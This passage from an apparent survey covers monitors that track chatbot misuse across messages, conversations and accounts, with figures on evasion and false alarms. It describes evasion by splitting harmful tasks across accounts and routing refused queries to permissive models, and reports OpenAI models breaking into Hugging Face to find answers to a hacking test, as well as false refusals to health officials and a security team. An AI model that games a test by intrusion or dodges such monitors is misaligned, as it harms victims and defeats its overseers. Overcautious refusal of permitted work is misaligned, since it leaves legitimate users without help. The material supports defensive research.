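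The error rates also depend on the customers. Anthropic measured the 0.05% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with dangerous chemistry. A company that sells laboratory supplies would see far more borderline questions, and the same classifiers might block many more of its customers' questions. The company could check this before launch by running the classifiers on real traffic and recording what they would have blocked, without blocking anything. Anthropic tested its new system this way on a month of traffic in December 2025.

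## Monitors that keep a record across messages and conversations

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss a task split across several. Researchers have therefore proposed monitors that record what each user asks for or receives and assess the whole record.

Separate conversations seem to help attackers. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine commercial models the parts of two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and making a simple incendiary weapon. They counted an attempt as successful if the answers together covered at least half of a checklist. That happened 18.7% of the time when all the parts came in one message, 26% when they came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Unlike Cisco's two tests, all three setups used the same harmful content. But separate conversations made little difference with GPT-5.4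 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026), a study of AI agents that work together, found that a detector reading one piece of a job at a time caught crudely divided attacks fairly well. When every piece looked harmless, that detector did no better than guessing, but a monitor that compared the pieces could still tell attacks from ordinary work.

### How weak evidence adds up

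Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious, and that each message is three times as likely to come from a malicious user as from an honest one. The odds start at about 1 to 10,000, and every message multiplies them by three:

odds after n messages ≈ 3^n to 10,000

After one such message, the odds that the user is an attacker are 3 to 10,000, so a filter that blocked these messages would turn away more than 3,000 honest people for every attacker. After five messages the odds are 243 to 10,000 (a probability of about 2%), and after nine they are 19,683 to 10,000, or about 2 to 1.

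This calculation assumes that the messages are independent, meaning that sending one such message doesn't make the next more likely among honest users or among malicious ones. Real messages aren't independent. If someone rewords the same question nine times, the nine messages provide little more evidence than one, and the odds stay near 3 to 10,000.

People's jobs also make their messages correlated. Suppose one honest user in 100 is a specialist, such as a virologist or a security consultant, who sends these messages as often as an attacker does, and all other honest users send them a third as often. After one message, the odds that the sender is an attacker are still about 3 to 10,000. But after nine messages, the record fits the attacker and each of the 100 specialists equally well, so the odds are about 1 to 100 instead of 2 to 1. More messages of the same kind can't raise the odds further,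 so a monitor needs a different kind of evidence, such as a refused request that stated a harmful purpose.

### Keeping a user's most suspicious messages

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (earlier titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), tested such a monitor on split-up questions about biology and cybersecurity. They wanted questions that a weak model couldn't answer, a guarded model would refuse, and a strong model could answer without its safeguards. Otherwise an attacker would gain nothing by splitting a question and sending the parts to the guarded model. About 1% of the machine-written candidates met all three conditions, which left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. They marked as correct the answers that several strong models agreed on, so the answer key may contain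 mistakes.

When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and got 1.3% right. A weak model that split the questions into parts and combined GPT-5's answers got 45.3% right, or 50.6% after it was trained to split them. The best ordinary jailbreak reached 18.7%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so GPT-5 contributed less than the 50.6% suggests.

The researchers then tried to detect the split questions with Llama Guard, a small open-weight classifier. They measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful message as more suspicious than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89, but split questions remained harder to detect.

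A classifier could judge users instead of single messages by reading each user's latest messages, but an attacker can then send enough harmless messages that the classifier no longer reads the harmful ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore stored the 30 most suspicious messages from each user's entire history and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a much larger model. A record evidently helps more when the model reading it is better at working out how the messages are related. The method requires one extra model call per message.

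Detection with an AUC of 0.86 would work less well in practice than the figure suggests. The table shows how many flags were wrong at a threshold set to catch 90% of attacks.

| Harmful share of an attacker's messages | Wrong flags, judging single messages | Wrong flags, judging stored messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.5% | 87.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 86.1% |
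| 1 in 4,000 | nearly 100% | 82.6% |

The record makes the monitor far less sensitive to harmless filler, but more than four in five of its flags were still wrong. A company that banned people based on these flags would mostly ban honest customers. The harmless messages in the test also came from questions about dangerous subjects, so ordinary customers, who mostly ask about other things, should set off fewer false alarms.

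### Watching a conversation as it grows

Another study from 2025, *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, applied the same idea within one conversation. Its monitor reads each new message with all the earlier ones and assesses them together. The study's dataset, DecomposedHarm, divides harmful jobs for AI agents into harmless-looking requests, which people checked. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reused 582 of these harmful jobs and 583 harmless ones. It reports that a typical job has seven parts and that mixing in unrelated requests makes the harm harder to recognise.

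Rereading the whole conversation at each turn takes more computation as the conversation grows. If all messages are equally long and the monitor can't reuse its earlier work, it will have read the equivalent of 28 messages in total by the seventh turn (1 + 2 + … + 7) and 91 by the thirteenth.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues credited a monitor for any warning given by the time the harmful job became possible, even at the first message. The benchmark's researchers counted a warning only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it finished the job. In one of their examples, an agent agrees at message 25 to send a phishing email and passes on the stolen data at message 68. A warning at message 1 would interrupt work that still looks ordinary, and one at message 71 would come too late. The better monitors reached an AUC of 0.95 on split jobs, but all 17 set-ups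 were poor at timing the first warning. A high AUC therefore doesn't rule out failures like the late refusal that Talos found.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine evidence from the whole conversation into one score. Their system rates the new message R from 1 to 5. It also works out a warning level H from two judgements: whether the conversation so far is heading towards harm, and whether the model's last answer could help someone cause it. Leaving out a small penalty for steadily rising risk, the score is

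risk = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

The system answers normally up to a risk score of 2, answers cautiously up to 3.5, and refuses above that. A message with R = 2 gets a normal answer after a harmless conversation, because H is 0 and the risk is 2. If the earlier turns instead give H a value of 2.4 (an invented figure), the risk is 2 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 3.8, and the system refuses the same message. The history counts for less when the new message is alarming by itself.

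Ma and colleagues tested the system on two small open-weight models, using two automated multi-turn attacks and two lists of harmful requests. The ranges cover the four combinations.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the defence | 84.3–100% | 73.0–92.0% |
| Attack success with it | 0.5–4.0% | 0.2–1.6% |
| False refusals without it | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| False refusals with it | 12.4% | 18.8% |
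| Time added per turn | about 15 seconds | about 22 seconds |

In one test, THRD, which takes earlier messages into account, let through 4.0% of attacks, while two older defences that judged each message separately let through 63.5% and 86.2%. THRD caught only 18% of attacks on Qwen and 29% of those on Llama at the first turn, but most of the rest became recognisable at the second. Shuffling the earlier messages raised the attack success rate by less than a percentage point, so the content of the history apparently matters more than its order.

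Once THRD has refused a message, it refuses everything else in that conversation. Without this rule, the attack success rate in one test rose from 1.59% to 5.15%. But Ma and colleagues measured false refusals only on single messages, so their results don't show how often an honest user would lose a long conversation over one misunderstood sentence. An attacker could also start a new conversation, because THRD's record ends with the old one. THRD's checks would take too long for most chatbots, although the researchers used a single consumer graphics card and a company could run the checks faster.

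*MultiBreak* reports less encouraging results for defences that work within a conversation. It tested two of them on its own collection of multi-turn attacks, with one attempt each.

| Model | No added defence | NBF-LLM | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.0% | 19.4% | not possible |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 24.0% | 18.1% |

X-Boundary requires changes to the model itself, so outsiders can't use it on GPT-4.1 mini. Both defences stopped most attacks, but about one in five still worked, even though *MultiBreak* uses conversations written in advance that can't adapt to a defence. The defences worked best against requests about weapons, fraud and hacking. Attacks still succeeded most often when they sought risky professional advice, adult content or harmful speech. THRD's lower attack success rates don't show that it is better, because it was tested against different attacks.

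### Recording what a user has obtained

OpenAI's safety context and a store of suspicious messages can both miss messages that look innocent. Isak and Dressman instead record what the user has obtained. For each kind of attack, experts list the components in advance, such as a fake login page and an email that leads people to it. After every conversation, a language model checks the chatbot's answers and notes which components the user now has. The record has a yes-or-no entry for each component, and a yes never changes back to no. The system flags a user who has collected enough components of one attack.

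In the surprise-party example, this method could catch Tom's question about the bread rolls if "knows about extra food" were on a list of things that give away a party. But someone would have to write that list before Tom started asking. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that their system can't detect an attack that no expert has broken down beforehand.

They compared three detectors on 336 cases:

| What the detector reads | Attacks caught | Flags that were right |
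|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The user's 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| The list of components obtained | 75.0% | about 95% |

Keeping a record made a large difference, but the choice between the two kinds mattered much less. The percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, in which the monitor using the component list caught only five more attacks than the one using stored messages. The component list had a clearer advantage when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one conversation. With 25 copies, the share of attacks caught fell from 73% to 66% with the component list and from 59% to 43% with stored messages.

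Half the test cases were attacks, so the results in the last column are much better than they would be in real use. The figures imply that the component list wrongly flagged six of the 168 harmless cases, a false alarm rate of about 3.6%. Among a million users with one attacker in every 10,000, it would catch 75 of the 100 attackers and flag about 35,700 honest people, so only about 0.2% of its flags would be right. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six false alarms and because some of the "harmless" cases were failed attacks, which a company might well want to know about.

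### Linking different accounts

Each record described so far covers only one user or one conversation, so an attacker can evade it by opening more accounts. In the earlier calculation, nine messages from one account brought the odds to 2 to 1. If the attacker splits those messages evenly across three accounts, the odds for each account are only 27 to 10,000.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, describes a system meant to link such accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then groups requests with similar content, regardless of who sent them. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, or a new request looks suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block the new one.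 Because this review is rare, about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor.

The researchers divided hacking tasks among many accounts and hid them in harmless traffic from coding assistants and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
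|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The linked monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But it did worse when there was more harmless traffic, and real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, it would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations, compared with 500 for Anthropic's final system. The comparison is rough because the two systems detect different things, but few companies would accept that many interruptions.

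Six people then attacked the monitor for two months with full access to its scores. They found that changes in vocabulary could scatter one attack over several groups, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a group too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems. They also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse a jailbreak across accounts. They conclude that the monitor "does not solve distributed misuse", since a determined attacker can still hide the connections.

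### Honest users with unusual work

Heavy users give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor that continuously checks a model's internal calculations for signs of hacking. With the monitor, 16 of 88 kinds of misuse succeeded undetected at least once, down from 77 without it. But in one test, some harmless sessions ran to about a million tokens, and the monitor flagged more of these sessions than classifiers that judged each session once, as a whole.

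These monitors don't have to raise many false alarms about heavy users, though. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a study of attempts to copy a medical chatbot by questioning it, used a suspicion score that builds up over 50 questions. In simulations of researchers asking long technical questions and students cramming for exams, the score never reached the limit of 0.6. But one in twenty student sessions scored about 0.57 or more, and real users are more varied than simulated ones.

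The specialists in the earlier calculation are harder to protect because they send the same messages as an attacker. Even a better monitor can't distinguish them without other evidence, such as proof of where they work. OpenAI already offers vetted professionals wider access, which helps a consultant at a known company more than a student or an amateur. For everyone else, a flag does much less damage if it leads to a request for more information instead of the permanent block that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assumed in their test.

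### Privacy and stored data

A company can't combine evidence from requests made months apart unless it keeps some record of the earlier ones. If it deletes its records after 30 days and an attacker asks one question every five weeks, the monitor has to judge each question without the previous ones.

The three designs differ in what they keep. The 2025 method stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, which may well include questions about drugs, illness or violence. Linking accounts is more intrusive because the system stores suspicious text from many people and a model reads it together. Isak and Dressman's component list needs only yes-or-no entries and no stored text, but the entries could still hurt someone if they leaked, especially if they suggested that the person had most of what they needed for a bomb.

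Storing less also makes mistakes harder to correct. When a user appeals against a flag, someone needs to read what the user wrote, because a list of entries can't show that the "fake login page" was a student's homework. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the entries for a long time and the text only for users close to the threshold. The company would then store less text, but a monitor would still have to read everyone's conversations.

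### Other companies and open models

In response to the problem of multiple accounts, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that each new account takes an attacker time and may require another payment method, and that switching between accounts can itself look unusual. They suggest that companies check customers' identities as banks do. This would make records more reliable, but everyone who uses a chatbot for something private would lose their anonymity.

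Identity checks at one company don't help when the attacker switches to a different model, as one offender in Talos's logs did. Isak and Dressman point out that an attacker could send each part of a job to whichever model is least likely to refuse it. None of these monitors would then have the whole record. Companies already share information about particular operations, but pooling records of ordinary users would make the privacy problem much worse.

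Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider keeping a record, and users can remove its refusal training fairly cheaply. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that monitoring commercial models is still worthwhile because the best open-weight models have lagged behind them, by at least six months according to a 2024 estimate. An attacker with a hard task would therefore still want help from a commercial model.

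Their own results show how quickly that argument can weaken. Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, answered 73% of the biology questions correctly without help. When it split the questions and used GPT-5's answers, it still got 73%, so even a perfect monitor on GPT-5 would not have lowered this attacker's score. Help from Gemini 2.5 raised the score to 85%. A commercial service can also offer speed and tools that an attacker lacks. These matter more for long jobs than for multiple-choice questions.

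## Biology and security questions in 2026: harmful answers and wrongful refusals

Monitors that keep records are meant to detect what a user is planning. That can be hard when the questions are about biology or hacking, even for a person who has read everything the user wrote. In 2026, chatbots gave dangerous answers about biological weapons to people who kept asking. In the same months, Claude refused to help health officials during an outbreak and a company during a break-in.

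### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the researchers gradually steered the conversations around the models' restrictions, a form of staged prompting.

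The test shows that all three chatbots can fail within five turns, but not how often they do or which is safest. Someone who starts twenty conversations and succeeds in one can truthfully say that the safeguards failed within five turns. The figure in Constantin's headline, "attack success rates hit 88%", is Grok's result from Cisco's separate study in May, and Grok wasn't one of the three chatbots in this test.

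The US Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, got similar results on other subjects when it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the office's investigators needed less than half a day to get detailed plans for deadly bombings and attacks on the power grid. Unlike Cisco, the office doesn't sell security products, so that commercial interest can't explain its findings.

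These results don't contradict FAR.AI's estimate that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,000. The watchdog tested the chatbots before Fable 5 came out, and someone who wants one plan doesn't need a method that works on most harmful requests.

The Journal also reported that hundreds of real users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some received step-by-step guides, which OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. Biology and counterterrorism experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers highly accurate and potentially usable in a mass-casualty attack, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

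A user who gets an accurate answer is still far from having a working weapon, and some of the users may only have been testing the chatbot. It also isn't settled whether chatbots create a new danger or only make existing information easier to find. As with phishing, measuring the added danger would require comparing what people learned from a chatbot with what the same people could have found without one.

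Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian summary of the investigation, describes a case in which a chatbot gave a user detailed instructions for making a poison. The user then wrote about wanting to kill their parents, so the clearest evidence of intent came after the answer, as it did with the denial-of-service tool in Cisco Talos's logs. Even without that evidence, the chatbot should have refused the first request, since very few people have a good reason to ask for such instructions.

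### What OpenAI did about it

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding bad answers after the release, yet the company lowered the model's risk rating that fall. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse requests too often, because that would block health researchers.

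The company suspended the accounts involved but reported none of the incidents to the authorities. US law didn't require it to, although OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people. Reporting everyone would have drawbacks too. If 300 people asked such questions and three were planning an attack (these numbers are invented), the police would also receive the names of 297 people who were curious, writing a novel or trying out the chatbot.

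The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. As CybersecAsia describes it, the bill mainly concerns what models can do and how they fail. It might not require developers to report a suspicious user whom the model correctly refused.

### Refusals during an outbreak

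The executives had a point about health researchers. In the spring of 2026, a hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius killed three people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ended its response on 24 June (Reuters, 2026). While the CDC was trying to trace the outbreak, Claude refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen", according to Digi.no.

The CDC doesn't appear to have published its own account, so it is unclear which version of Claude its staff used, how many questions Claude refused and whether the refusals slowed the investigation. The word "pathogen" may not have triggered the refusals. The classifiers described in Anthropic's papers score whole texts or exchanges, and people tracing an outbreak can hardly avoid the word, so it would appear in most of their questions, including any that a classifier blocked for some other reason.

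In May, a forum member called pell gave a first-hand account of a similar refusal in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*. When pell asked Claude how it would develop a vaccine against hantavirus, the safety filters of Claude Opus 4.7 paused the chat. A notice said that the filters occasionally pause "normal, safe chats" and offered to continue with Sonnet 4, a weaker model. One forum post is weak evidence, but it makes the report about the CDC easier to believe.

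A weaker model's answer can also mislead people who don't know they are getting one. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic promised in June, after a backlash over silent downgrades, that requests flagged on Fable 5 would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that programmers would receive a reason for each refusal. The visible fallback would be an improvement for health officials, because they would know when an answer came from the weaker model.

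Blocking many harmless biology questions can still be a reasonable choice. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, h the cost of answering a harmful request and c the cost of refusing a harmless one. Answering then has an expected cost of p × h, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. Refusing is better when

p > c / (c + h)

If a wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm and a harmful answer about a virus does 10,000, the company should refuse any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful, and nearly all its refusals could be mistakes. If an outbreak raises the harm of wrongly refusing the CDC to 1,000 units, the threshold rises to about 9%. But a classifier that reads only the text can't identify users who work for the CDC, so it applies the everyday threshold in an emergency. The low false-refusal rates that Anthropic measured on ordinary traffic don't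 show how often an agency whose staff ask about viruses all day would be wrongly refused.

### A refusal during a break-in

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, describes in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) how autonomous AI agents broke into part of its systems over a weekend. The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team wanted a language model to reconstruct what had happened, and tried leading commercial models first.

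The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, so no stolen passwords or other sensitive data left the company. The analysis, which would usually take days, took hours.

Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models at first. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a later technical report identified them as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards didn't distinguish between analyzing an attack program and launching one.

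This was a false refusal by Anthropic's own standard, since the permitted uses it listed for Fable 5 include studying malicious software. The case also differs from the login notice that a bank and a fraudster might both want. A security team asks for a timeline of a past attack, which is much less useful to an attacker than a new attack program. A classifier that gave enough weight to the requested answer could have used that difference. Still, an attacker could paste in someone else's program and ask how it works, so the boundary isn't always clear.

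The attackers were OpenAI's own models, which were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and went looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the work took the models hours, while a skilled person would have needed weeks. Attacks at that speed give defenders good reason to want an AI model of their own.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before anything goes wrong. The advice is sensible, though it also suits Hugging Face, whose business depends on people downloading models. Smaller firms may lack the hardware or staff to follow it.

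### Five accounts with unclear purposes

Knowing who was asking would have settled the CDC and Hugging Face cases, but that isn't enough in every case. Anthropic's September 2026 collection of investigations includes five in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons.

| Research | What the safeguards did | What worried Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the request for a grant application | The plan to do the work at a military institute |
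| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher on the weakest models | The danger of a pandemic, and a disguised location |
| How relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Let a complete grant application through | Findings that could help strengthen a virus as well as weaken it |
| Cataloguing and redesigning venoms | Mostly let the work through | State support, and substances that could paralyse people |
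| Redesigning toxins | Mostly let the work through | A request to keep the substances' names vague in progress reports |

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these people meant harm. It describes them as working scientists and withholds their names, institutions and countries. All five projects could have led to better treatments or a better understanding of disease. The venom researchers, for example, wanted to develop painkillers.

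Most of the accounts also hid their locations, but this is weak evidence about their purpose. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so any scientist there has to disguise their location to use it. Suppose 1,000 scientists in such a country use Claude and ten of them are working on a weapon. If all 1,000 disguise their location, learning that one of them did so leaves the odds that they are working on a weapon at 10 to 990.

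The request for vague names is harder to dismiss, though scientists also hide unpublished work from competitors. Even a frank conversation with the researcher might not settle the question. Anthropic points to the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Those scientists could have passed an interview about their intentions because they didn't know the programme's purpose.

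In the smallpox case, someone using an account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen customers had Claude Opus 5 write the whole grant application in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the application focused explicitly on weakening the virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen what makes a virus dangerous.

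The first case shows how complaints about false refusals can be used as cover. The virologists reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of researchers. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this routing because the developers said it was meant to reduce excessive refusals, which was believable after the CDC's experience.

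Anthropic considers the bird flu case a partial success. Its classifiers block such work on stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. But Claude also offered Sonnet 4 to the forum user with the vaccine question. The same restriction kept both people from using the stronger models, although only the researcher's work worried Anthropic.

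In the two toxin cases, the classifiers worked as intended but did not block the research. Anthropic had designed them to keep beginners away from known weapons, and these users were trained scientists working on new substances. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts for breaking its location rules, so it never had to decide whether the research was harmful.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that the company "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats". "Voluntarily" is accurate because no law required Anthropic to act, but "blocked" is too generous. Anthropic banned accounts in these cases, though in three of the five, Claude had already done much of what the users wanted.

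These five were the worrying exceptions. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Blocking everyone at those institutions would mainly have stopped ordinary scientists.

### How vetted access works

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, an approach known as vetted access. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, while everyone else gets the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, as Fable 5.2. OpenAI similarly offers wider access to vetted professionals.

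Vetting gives the company evidence that the text of a request doesn't contain. By the earlier calculation, the company should refuse when the probability of harm is above about 1 in 10,000. Suppose the same question about viruses is harmful once in 1,000 times when it comes from the public, but once in 100,000 times when it comes from an approved laboratory. The company should then refuse the public and answer the laboratory.

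Well-known institutions gain the most, because the CDC, a large hospital or an established security firm can easily prove its identity. The public may also gain some protection, because a company can be stricter with unknown users once genuine specialists have another way to get access. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, wants companies to restrict a broader range of biological information to approved users, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

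Students, independent security researchers and small laboratories gain much less, because they have less proof to offer. If a company becomes stricter with the public because specialists have their own version, these groups are worse off than before.

Location can also matter. Newsday reported that when Anthropic's models returned in July after the US government's restrictions, Fable 5 was widely available, but Mythos 5 went only to selected US-based organisations that the federal government had approved. Under that rule, a foreign health agency tracing an outbreak like the one on the Hondius could have used Fable 5 but not Mythos 5.

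A company that applies for access during a break-in may also get its answer too late. Hugging Face, for example, needed help within hours. Approving likely victims and emergency services in advance would prevent this delay, but nobody can list every organisation that will need to study an attack.

### How well vetting works

There is very little evidence on whether vetting keeps dangerous users out. In Anthropic's September collection, the only misuse of a Fable or Mythos-class model was one attempt to copy a model's abilities. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of the months covered, far fewer people can use Mythos, and the collection includes only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

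Checking users' identities can be difficult. In June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). An application process allows more time for checks, but it has to establish each applicant's purpose as well as their nationality, and the five biology cases show how uncertain a person's purpose can be.

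Approving an organisation also gives access to everyone who works there. If Anthropic approved 1,000 organisations with 200 users each, and one user in 10,000 wanted to misuse the model (these numbers are invented), 20 such people would have access. Some specialists quoted by Ynetnews think chatbots could be especially dangerous in the hands of trained scientists, who are also the most likely to pass the vetting. Approved users therefore still need account checks and a few firm limits.

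Outsiders can also use an approved customer's access. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform, the platform's users still reached Claude through partner services that don't retain what people write. Anthropic now considers it necessary to keep some data for safe access to advanced biology. Keeping data would help investigators, but hospitals and security firms often have good reasons not to let a supplier store their questions.

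The scheme also depends on the public version's safeguards, because both versions use the same underlying model. In June, Amazon researchers reportedly used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026). Anyone who can do that has less need to apply for Mythos or steal someone else's access to it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many organisations apply for wider access, how many they reject, how long a decision takes or how often an approved user breaks the rules, so for now outsiders have to trust the companies' judgement of their own customers. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the public to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national-security risks.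 Such a review could also cover how the companies vet applicants. Investigators could apply with false credentials and count how often they succeed, then follow genuine applications from small laboratories to see how many the companies wrongly reject.
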